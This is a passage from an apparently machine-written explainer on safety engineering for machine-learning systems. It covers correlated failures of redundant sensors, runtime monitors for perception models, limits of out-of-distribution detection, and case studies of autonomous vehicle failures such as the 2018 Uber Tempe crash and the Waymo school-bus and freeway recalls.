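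Littlewood and Miller's refinement also applies here. The camera detected 17 percent of traffic cones that the lidar missed, but only 3 percent of trucks, because a small object returns few laser pulses even when it is easy to see in a picture. But both detectors missed 46 percent of bicycles, compared with 23 percent of cars, so the protection from a second sensor also depends on the type of road user.

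Cao and colleagues had no radar and could not separate the effects of weather or lighting, the conditions where the sensors' different physics should matter most. Other work identifies shared weaknesses without giving a correlation. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) describes an earlier comparison in which experts found that reflective and transparent objects cause trouble for both cameras and lidar.

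Faults that occur after the sensors collect data can also cancel the benefit of using sensors that work on different physical principles. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it is reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when the cause is a single environmental problem such as glare, but this assumption can be wrong when software delays or freezes the data before the system combines it. A calibration error is harder to notice because each sensor seems healthy even though the car misaligns their measurements.

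### What a dependent safeguard is still worth

Redundancy can still help when safeguards do not fail independently. If either of two safeguards can stop the machine, harm requires both to fail, which cannot happen more often than the better one fails. Dependence reduces the benefit of the second safeguard but does not by itself make the pair worse at catching danger than the better one alone. The drawback is more false alarms, because either safeguard can stop the machine needlessly.

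Voting can still be worthwhile when versions do not fail independently, as Knight and Leveson's own programs show. On average, a single version failed about 700 times in a million tests, and a majority vote of three failed about 40 times, a 17-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated its failures by a factor of about 40.

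The benefit varies widely. In Bishop's review, voting among three versions reduced the failure rate by an average factor of 4 for the NASA programs and 13 for a set of flight-control programs that had been tested much more heavily. These averages depend on how they are estimated, since the rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a factor of about 30 for the NASA programs. Bishop advises combining diversity with careful quality control, because two correct versions will always outvote one faulty one.

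It also helps if the system can stop safely when its safeguards disagree. Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if their results differed. A signal could then be dangerously wrong only if both programs made the same mistake, and any other error only delayed a train.

Writing several versions of a program does not protect against a wrong requirement. Every correct implementation of the Warsaw braking logic would have kept reverse thrust locked. Bishop therefore suggests diversity at a higher level, with safeguards that do different things. Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors, for example, have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms.

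The money spent on N-version programming might also do more good if spent on better testing or formal proof. Knight and Leveson complained that almost none of the university experiments had made this comparison at equal cost.

### How much credit to give

To find the chance that safeguards A and B both fail, engineers need to know how often B fails when A has already failed. Multiplying their separate failure rates assumes that this equals B's overall failure rate. Engineers can measure it instead by collecting a large set of A's failures, running B on the same inputs, and counting how many it catches. If B catches all of n independent failures, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about 3/n of A's failures. Catching all of 30 failures therefore supports a claim of a tenfold reduction in risk, and catching all of 300 supports a hundredfold one. A camera model that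 misses one person in 100 should produce about 30 misses in 3,000 labelled pictures of people.

The same method becomes impractical for very reliable parts. Suppose a carmaker wants two sensing systems to fail together no more than once in a billion hours. If their failures are independent, each can fail as often as once in 32,000 hours, which is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected redundancy to greatly reduce testing. But a correlation of just 0.01 would make them fail together about once in 3 million hours. To show that the correlation is low enough to meet the target, engineers would need around 95,000 failures of one system, or 3 billion hours of driving. Gottschalk and colleagues also conclude, by another route, that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so redundancy no longer reduces the testing needed.

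Engineers can thus support a moderate claim about how rarely both safeguards fail together, but they usually cannot justify multiplying two small failure rates. Even the moderate claim requires data on the relevant failures. The correlation between camera and lidar misses was 0.16 close to the car and 0.51 far away, so a single average would understate the second sensor's benefit close to the car and overstate it far away. Recordings from a well-maintained test car also contain few frozen images or misaligned sensors, so engineers have to create such faults deliberately and check whether both safeguards fail. They also have to repeat the measurement after retraining either model.

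Measuring how often two checkers make the same mistake also requires knowing the right answers, because during operation the checkers just agree. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of these shared errors without labels, by asking both models about opposite claims. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they share an error, and nobody needs to know which claim is false to detect it. This method gives a lower limit on the number of shared errors but no useful upper limit, because two models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one look the same as two models that are right.

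Without labelled evidence about how often two safeguards fail together, the only safe estimate of their joint failure rate is the failure rate of the better one alone. For two checkers that are each wrong 1 percent of the time, that is 100 in 10,000. Any lower estimate depends on an untested assumption about how their errors are related.

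## Can software tell when a model is wrong?

Engineers can count a model's errors in the laboratory because somebody has labelled the test pictures with the right answers. In operation there are no labels, so software called a runtime monitor has to estimate from other signs whether each output is reliable.

In practice, monitors detect signs that an error is likely, because a monitor that always detected the model's errors could replace the model. Fog on the camera lens, for example, is a reason to distrust the model regardless of its output.

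Sometimes a simple sensor avoids the problem. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that compares its braking distance with the distance a laser measures to the nearest obstacle, whatever that obstacle is. Emergency braking in a car is harder, because the car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for a moving vehicle. The laser cannot tell them apart, and stopping for everything would avoid this error but make the car hardly usable.

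### Where to look for trouble

A model can fail on an input for several reasons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain but appears in too few training pictures. The detector may also fail to learn other signs because of how its developers set up the training.

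In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) match a type of monitor to each of these problems. They built a simple version of each monitor for a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

An operating-conditions monitor checks conditions against rules that people wrote in advance. Here the rules set ranges for six measurements of the aircraft's position and attitude. For instance, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and rolled no more than 10 degrees to either side. The monitor rejected a picture if any of the six was out of range. Engineers can verify such a monitor like ordinary software, provided the position sensors are accurate.

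An input monitor compares each picture with the training data. This one measured brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). It rejected any picture with a value that was extreme compared with the training set.

A model-behaviour monitor checks what happens inside the model. The researchers recorded the numbers in a late layer of the network each time it correctly found a runway during training. They sorted these records into groups and drew a box around each group, bounded by the range of its values. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when a detection produces numbers outside every box.

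### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

A monitor that rejects everything catches every error, so engineers have to measure lost operation as well as safety. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three quantities for this:

- Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- Residual hazard is how much less safe the monitored system is than one with a perfect model.
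- Availability cost is how much useful operation the monitor takes away.

In the simplest version, each measure is a share of a set of labelled pictures. Safety gain is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the model gets wrong and the monitor accepts, so these two shares add up to the model's error rate. Availability cost is the share that the model gets right and the monitor rejects.

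Scoring a monitor image by image can make it look much better than it is. Guerin and colleagues tested one in 53 driving-simulator runs in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while faults such as glare, rain or noise degraded the camera image. The monitor stopped the car if contrast fell too low or if detections appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. It caught about three-quarters of the model's errors on individual images and rejected only 6.5 percent of images needlessly. But about 15 percent of the runs would have ended in a collision without the monitor, and it prevented only half of those collisions. It also cut availability by 80 percent, because the car did not restart after an alarm, so a single false alarm ended the run.

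False alarms can reduce safety too, because rejecting a good option is dangerous if there is no other. In another of their tests, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site, and a monitor rejected sites that looked dangerous. The monitor removed about 80 percent of the hazard when the researchers scored each candidate site separately, but only about a third when they scored the place where the drone came down.

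### Looking for runways

Dario and colleagues trained their runway detector on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 others. They counted an answer as correct only if the model drew a box around the runway and the area this box shared with the true one was at least 70 percent of the area the two covered together. By this strict standard, the model was wrong on 20.2 percent of the pictures.

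The last two columns of the table follow from the published figures in the others.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Alarms that were real errors | Errors among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% | 19.6% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% | 18.1% |
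| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught 48 percent of the errors but rejected 41 percent of all the pictures. Rejecting 41 percent at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors. The model was nearly as likely to be wrong about an accepted picture as about any picture. Only the model-behaviour monitor did clearly better than chance, catching 20 percent of the errors while rejecting 11 percent of the pictures.

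Dario and colleagues rightly emphasize that the monitors complement each other, since the combined safety gain is not far below the sum of the separate ones, but monitors that rejected pictures at random would complement each other as well. The researchers also conclude that the availability is too low for safety-critical use, though they chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories. An engineer may also want to reject a picture taken outside the agreed conditions even if the model happens to get it right.

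They then spoiled the test pictures with brightness changes, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, one like a lens out of focus and one like frosted glass. Under the mildest noise the model was still right on 68 percent of pictures. The input monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8 percent of all pictures, which stopped nearly all operation. The model-behaviour monitor caught only 12 percent of the errors under the same noise and 6 percent under the strongest, probably because the noise also distorted the model's internal numbers, which the monitor relied on.

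The input monitor can also miss errors caused by some kinds of image distortion. Under medium-strength frosted-glass blur, the model was wrong on 39 percent of pictures, and the input monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. The blur evidently did not change brightness, saturation, entropy or edges enough to look unusual.

### Looking for missed pedestrians

A monitor can do better if it learns from the model's actual mistakes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one to recognize photographs in which a standard object detector had missed a person.

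The monitor compares two summaries of the same photograph, one from inside the detector and the other from DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on a large collection of unlabelled pictures. A small network converts each summary into a list of 64 numbers, treated as an arrow in a 64-dimensional space. Training makes the two arrows point the same way when the detector has found everyone and different ways when it has missed someone. The monitor accepts the photograph if the angle between the arrows is small enough. Two random arrows in so many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so an input that makes either summary meaningless should raise an alarm by default.

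Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5 percent of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone. They then measured recall, the share of people the detector found, in the photographs the monitor accepted. They tested the monitor with the same threshold on familiar photographs and on six unfamiliar styles.

| Pictures | People found, no monitor | People found in accepted pictures |
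|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Average of the six unfamiliar styles | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The monitor removed 57 percent of the misses from what the system accepted on familiar photographs, and about 7 percent on the unfamiliar styles. The paper's conclusion reports 85 percent recall for both, which its results table contradicts. The bad-weather results matter most to an engineer, because a car will rarely encounter images such as tattoos of pedestrians. In bad weather, the monitor removed 16 percent of the misses, and the detector still overlooked more than a quarter of the people in pictures that the monitor had passed as safe.

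The monitor could still spot some trouble in unfamiliar styles. Given one picture in which the detector had found everyone and one in which it had missed someone, the monitor scored the first as safer about 80 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent on familiar photographs. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from a threshold that was set on familiar photographs. Resetting it would require labelled pictures in the new style, which aren't available when the style is unexpected.

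### When errors are rare, most alarms are false

The runway model was wrong on a fifth of its pictures. A model fit to control a machine should be wrong much less often, which changes the chance that an alarm is correct.

Suppose a model is wrong on 1 frame in 1,000. A monitor catches 90 percent of its errors and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the correct frames. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are wrong, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms on the other 99,900, so only 90 of its 5,085 alarms are real, or about 1 in 56. The monitor misses 10 errors, or 1 in every 10,000 frames.

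In general, if the model's error rate is p, the monitor catches a share c of the errors, and its false-alarm rate on correct frames is f, then

share of alarms that are real = cp / (cp + f(1 − p)).

The table keeps the same monitor and changes only the model.

| Model's error rate | Alarms that are real | Wrong frames that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 | 1 in 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 1,000 |
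| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 56 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 560 | 1 in 100,000 |

A better model makes the system safer but leaves fewer errors for the monitor to detect, while false alarms stay about as frequent. At ten frames a second, this monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds, and a human supervisor would soon stop taking its alarms seriously. If the model's error rate were 1 in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.09 percent for half the alarms to be real.

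Engineers can reduce the problem by acting only when an alarm persists over several frames. This filters out brief glitches, but it delays the response and does not remove false alarms that last as long as the scene does. A mild response helps more, because a car that slows slightly at each alarm can tolerate many more alarms than an aircraft that abandons its landing at each one.

### Why no detector works everywhere

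Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, under broad conditions, no method can produce a monitor that recognizes every unfamiliar input.

In their setting, an algorithm trains only on familiar data, then has to classify familiar inputs and flag any others. It does not know in advance what the unfamiliar data will look like or how common they will be. Detection is "learnable" if, with enough training data, the algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best rule available to it for every possible mixture of familiar and unfamiliar data.

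Fang and colleagues' first impossibility theorem applies when nothing limits what the data may be, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Suppose half of the familiar pictures and half of the unfamiliar ones are of a kind that could be either. If only 1 picture in 100 is unfamiliar, the best rule accepts these ambiguous pictures and is wrong on 0.5 percent of all pictures. If 99 in 100 are unfamiliar, the best rule rejects them. Nobody can tell from the training data which situation will arise, and the best rule for either one is badly wrong in the other.

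One might hope that the problem disappears when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Another of their theorems shows that it can remain, under three conditions:

- For any input, the detector could in principle learn a rule that flags it.
- The detector has limited flexibility, in the technical sense that it has a finite VC dimension. Neural networks of the usual kinds generally do.
- There is no limit on how many different inputs a rule may accept.

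These conditions are ordinary. In standard machine learning, limited flexibility normally guarantees that a model can learn from examples, but it is not enough here because no examples of the unfamiliar kind are available. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones without fixing a threshold.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the result by dropping the limit on flexibility. They also disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues about when detection is possible. Their counterexample uses rules that accept every point on a line from 0 to 1 except one, and no finite number of familiar points shows which one is missing. They proved that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below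 α(1 − α) in every case where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. If 10 percent of inputs are unfamiliar, that limit is 9 percent, compared with a 10 percent error rate for a detector that never raises an alarm.

Detection becomes possible when engineers know more about the inputs, for instance that every unfamiliar input is at least a certain distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this works given enough data, but that nobody can say beforehand how much is enough unless the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size. Without that limit, the method is little help to an engineer who has to argue in advance that a detector is good enough.

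Fang and colleagues give another condition for cases with a limited number of possible familiar distributions. In these cases, detection is learnable if and only if a single rule can be close to the best both at handling familiar inputs and at flagging any unfamiliar ones that appear.

Some real tasks probably meet such conditions. A sorting machine that handles one kind of bottle may never receive anything that is nearly a bottle. On a railway, by contrast, fog thickens gradually, so there is no gap between the fog in the training pictures and the fog that makes the model fail. The theorems rule out a universal detector, but they do not determine how well a particular detector works on a particular railway line. Garov and Chaudhuri think existing methods may work as well as they do because real data are easier to handle than the worst case.

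### Uncertain, distant and unfamiliar

A separate objection, made in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), is that most of the usual methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs check either whether the model is uncertain or whether its internal numbers are far from those it produced in training. Neither is the same as checking whether the input is unfamiliar.

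A model that has learned only to tell cats from dogs can be confident that an aeroplane is a dog if the aeroplane has a feature the model uses to tell dogs from cats. It can also be uncertain about a familiar photograph that contains both animals. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar pictures. On average, methods based on uncertainty also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones.

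Distance measures fail to detect an unfamiliar input when the model never learned the features that distinguish it from familiar ones. In one experiment, a network was trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. The training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and a standard distance measure separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

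The common remedies help less than one would expect:

- Larger models learn more features, but slowly. Even with a very large one trained on internet-scale data, a classifier that had seen both familiar and unfamiliar examples could not fully separate them.
- Ensembles treat disagreement among several models as a warning. As the training data grow, the models agree more, including about things that none of them has seen.
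- Training on examples of outliers improved detection on most of the benchmarks, but it cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered versions of familiar things. It works best when the real surprises resemble the practice ones.

Li and colleagues make a strong case against using uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. It is a weaker case against monitors in general, because unfamiliarity isn't quite what engineers need to detect. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. For example, a model may work well in snow, even if it was never trained on it, and still miss a man in a grey coat on an ordinary afternoon.

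The pedestrian results support training monitors to detect errors directly. On familiar photographs, three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs raised recall from 64.3 percent to no more than 65.5 percent, while the monitor trained on real misses reached 84.5 percent. But such a monitor can learn only from failures that somebody has already collected, and on sketches, two of the standard methods outperformed it.

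### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting a monitor's threshold with a guarantee. Agia (2026) uses it in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* to limit false alarms from robot monitors.

Engineers can set an alarm threshold by running the robot several times and scoring each successful run for how erratic the robot's behaviour was. The highest score becomes the threshold. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With ten earlier successful runs, the chance that the new one scores highest and sets off a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 11. More runs lower this limit. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the robot's model works or how the scores are distributed.

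The limit holds only if the new run statistically resembles the old ones, and a monitor matters most when it doesn't. The limit also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia notes that guaranteeing that a monitor catches failures would also require data from failed runs.

Engineers with labelled failures can use the same method to limit the share of failures a monitor misses, but the guarantee still holds only on average. Suppose a monitor for the train door is guaranteed to overlook no more than 1 percent of the passengers the model has missed. If 1 in 100 of those passengers uses a wheelchair, the monitor could overlook every one of them and the guarantee would still hold. Engineers can calibrate separately for wheelchair users if they think of it and have enough examples. They cannot do that for every combination of passenger, light level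 and camera angle, because almost all of them are new.

### Narrow tasks

Monitors do better when the machine does one task and the monitor can watch it for a while. Agia and colleagues built a monitor called Sentinel for robots that learned tasks by imitating people. Its two parts check for different kinds of failure.

One part checks for erratic behaviour. The robot plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. When the robot is doing well, the plans mostly agree where they overlap. The monitor adds up the disagreements and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set by conformal prediction.

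A robot can also do the wrong thing consistently, such as stalling or putting an object in the wrong place. To detect this, Sentinel sends video of the run, a description of the task and its time limit to a general-purpose model that can interpret images. It uses the model to check whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, the check on plans caught only 44 percent of them. The two checks together caught 93 percent, with a false-alarm rate 7 percentage points higher.

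On a real robot that had to push a chair into place, Sentinel detected all 10 failures in 20 runs and raised one false alarm in the 10 successful runs. It did far better than the runway monitors, and much of the difference comes from the task. The robot had one goal and a known time limit, and Sentinel could assess several seconds of behaviour, whereas the runway monitors had to assess each picture by itself.

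Ten failures is a small sample. A monitor that misses a quarter of all failures would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of catching ten in a row. Sentinel also detects failures as they happen rather than before, and it took almost ten seconds on average to raise the alarm, which is fast enough for a chair but too slow for a closing train door.

### What a field trial would have to count

These tests used stored pictures, simulators and a few runs of a real robot. To find out how well a monitor works in service, an operator could first record its alarms without acting on them. People would then label a random sample of frames, including some the monitor had accepted, because any errors it missed would be among those. To show with 95 percent confidence that the model is wrong on no more than 1 accepted frame in 10,000, they would need to check about 30,000 independently chosen accepted frames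 and find no errors.

Silent running can't show what happens once alarms start to stop trains. To find out, the operator would have to switch the monitor on for some trips, chosen at random, and off for others that keep all their existing safeguards. The comparison should count injuries, near misses and minutes of delay across the whole railway, including any harm from needless stops. Injuries would probably be too rare to give a quick answer, so the comparison would rely mostly on near misses, which the operator would have to define before the trial began. Guerin and colleagues warn that a monitor's results hold only for the model and operating conditions tested, so the operator would have to repeat at least the silent part of the trial for a retrained model.

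## Can software predict people who respond to it?

A runtime monitor can at best confirm that a model has recognized what is in front of a car. The driving software must also predict what the people there will do next, and nobody can label an image with the correct prediction when it is taken.

Sensors measure things like position and speed, so software has to infer a person's intentions from those measurements. The training data also contains few examples of unusual behaviour, and people change what they do once the machine is on the street. More data helps with the first two problems but less with the third, because data collected before a system is deployed doesn't include people's responses to it.

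### Guessing what somebody intends

A person at the kerb may be about to cross or waiting for a lift, and their position and speed are the same either way. Software often handles this ambiguity by classifying each object and assuming the typical goal of its class, for example that a vehicle will follow its lane. These environmental assumptions about people are usually right because most people behave typically.

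Sometimes a person gives no signal that software could interpret. On 23 January 2026, during school drop-off in Santa Monica, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. A driverless Waymo car hit the child, who had minor injuries, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Until the child appeared, the only evidence of danger was the surroundings, which included other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars. A driver can slow down for those without predicting what any particular person will do.

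### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The table shows how the software then classified her and where it expected her to go. It is based on the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

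| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between staying put and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
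| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software based each prediction on the typical goal of the object's class and on its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded that history and treated the woman as a new object, usually a stationary one. If a classification lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, which was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. Neither prediction put her in front of the car, although she was walking across the road the whole time.

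Even if the software had classified her correctly, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB concluded that the design made no allowance for jaywalking.

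Uber's software did not allow for people crossing in the middle of the block, although the company knew that they do. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their human operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, so a lack of data does not explain the omission. Uber even used motorized dummies to train the operators for such encounters.

When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the safety driver to step in. The driver was looking down, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

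The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted its own emergency braking. Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Still, emergency braking only has to detect that somebody is on a collision course, which is easier than working out where that person means to go.

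Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal. In Uber's own simulation, the new version recognized the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that Uber fixed this fault, but little evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrian behaviour.

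### Waymo and the school buses

In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. That December, Waymo explained the cause in a recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The software included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended. After the change, the software could classify a car that was correctly waiting as being in the bus's way, and the car would then drive on to clear the road. The features had not caused this problem in earlier releases. Changing how software predicts people's intentions can therefore create a hazard in an unchanged part of the program.

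The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions, and it had updated every car by 17 November 2025.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that certain updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo kept installing the fix for another 12 days, so some of those five may have involved cars without it.

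NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. This failure differed from the one in the recall because the car stopped and asked for help, but the worker's answer was wrong.

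On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, noting that most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Most incidents could fall after the fix even if they had become much rarer, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). A rate of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus would show how much the fix helped, but neither NHTSA's statement nor Waymo's provides one.

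### Closed lanes

Waymo's problems with freeway construction have been harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. As with the school buses, a sensible rule could override a more important one, in this case staying out of construction zones.

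Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software and resumed on 25 June. The update was meant to help the software recognize construction zones, give them more priority and slow a car that might be in one.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes how, the next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an imminent hazard. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere but kept testing with people behind the wheel.

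By 30 November Waymo had issued two further recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already corrected with new software. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The state wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has set no date for lifting the ban.

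The recall documents list 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and, after the fix, 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The comparison is rough because Waymo chose which events to list and the cars may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn. The rate per mile may therefore have fallen, but the fix did not eliminate the problem. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

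A police car holding back traffic looks much like any other slow car to software that uses only position and speed. The software needs to recognize that the officer wants everyone to stay behind, but a fleet may encounter few examples of this. According to NHTSA, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025. If people do something unusual once every million miles, a fleet of that size encounters it about 100 times a year, which is enough to learn from. But a variation that makes up 1 percent of those cases appears only about once a year. Engineers can simulate more examples, but only of variations they have thought of.

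### The robot that stops in a crowd

A machine that treats people as moving obstacles can also be too cautious to work. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. A robot crossing a busy hall predicts where each person will be, and becomes less certain the further ahead it looks. Suppose it can predict where a walker will be in three seconds only to within a metre on either side. Each person then blocks a strip two metres wide, and a row of people two metres apart blocks the whole hall. The robot finds no safe path, so it stops or makes a needless detour.

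More precise predictions would help, but Trautman and Krause argued that even perfect ones would not be enough if they ignored the robot's effect on people. A dense crowd may have no gap wide enough for a robot until people shift a little to let it through, as they do for each other. The researchers therefore predicted the paths of the robot and the people jointly, and favoured combinations in which they all kept clear of each other.

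In *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), Trautman, Ma and colleagues later tested this idea in 488 runs with a real robot among people. A planner that did not expect people to cooperate behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. The cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly 0.8 people per square metre.

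The robot now depends on people making room. That is reasonable at walking pace, when a mistake may mean a bumped shin, but much less reasonable for a car at 30 miles per hour.

### A game at the kerb

People can also learn that the machine will make room for them. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which each side would rather go first but both lose badly if neither gives way. Pedestrians usually let human drivers go first because a driver may be drunk, distracted or aggressive. A driverless car is none of these, and pedestrians know that its designers want it to stop, so they have less reason to wait.

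Some invented numbers show the effect. Let the time saved by crossing now be worth 1 unit to the pedestrian, and being hit cost 1 million. If p is the chance that the approaching vehicle fails to stop, crossing is worthwhile when

p × 1,000,000 < 1.

If human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 10,000, the expected harm from stepping out is 100, so the pedestrian waits. If a driverless car fails to stop 1 time in 10 million, the expected harm is 0.1, so the pedestrian steps out. The pedestrian acts differently only because they expect the car to be more likely to stop.

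Millard-Ball was mainly concerned with how this would affect cities. Driverless cars might become too slow to be attractive, pedestrians might take over some streets, or governments might respond with fences and stricter jaywalking laws. The safety concern is that a pedestrian who trusts the car completely may step out too close for any vehicle to stop in time, or may mistake a human-driven car for a driverless one.

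### Anti-lock brakes in Munich

Risk compensation is when people take more risks because something makes them safer. In the best-known field study, published in 1994, Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared Munich taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard. The taxis were otherwise the same.

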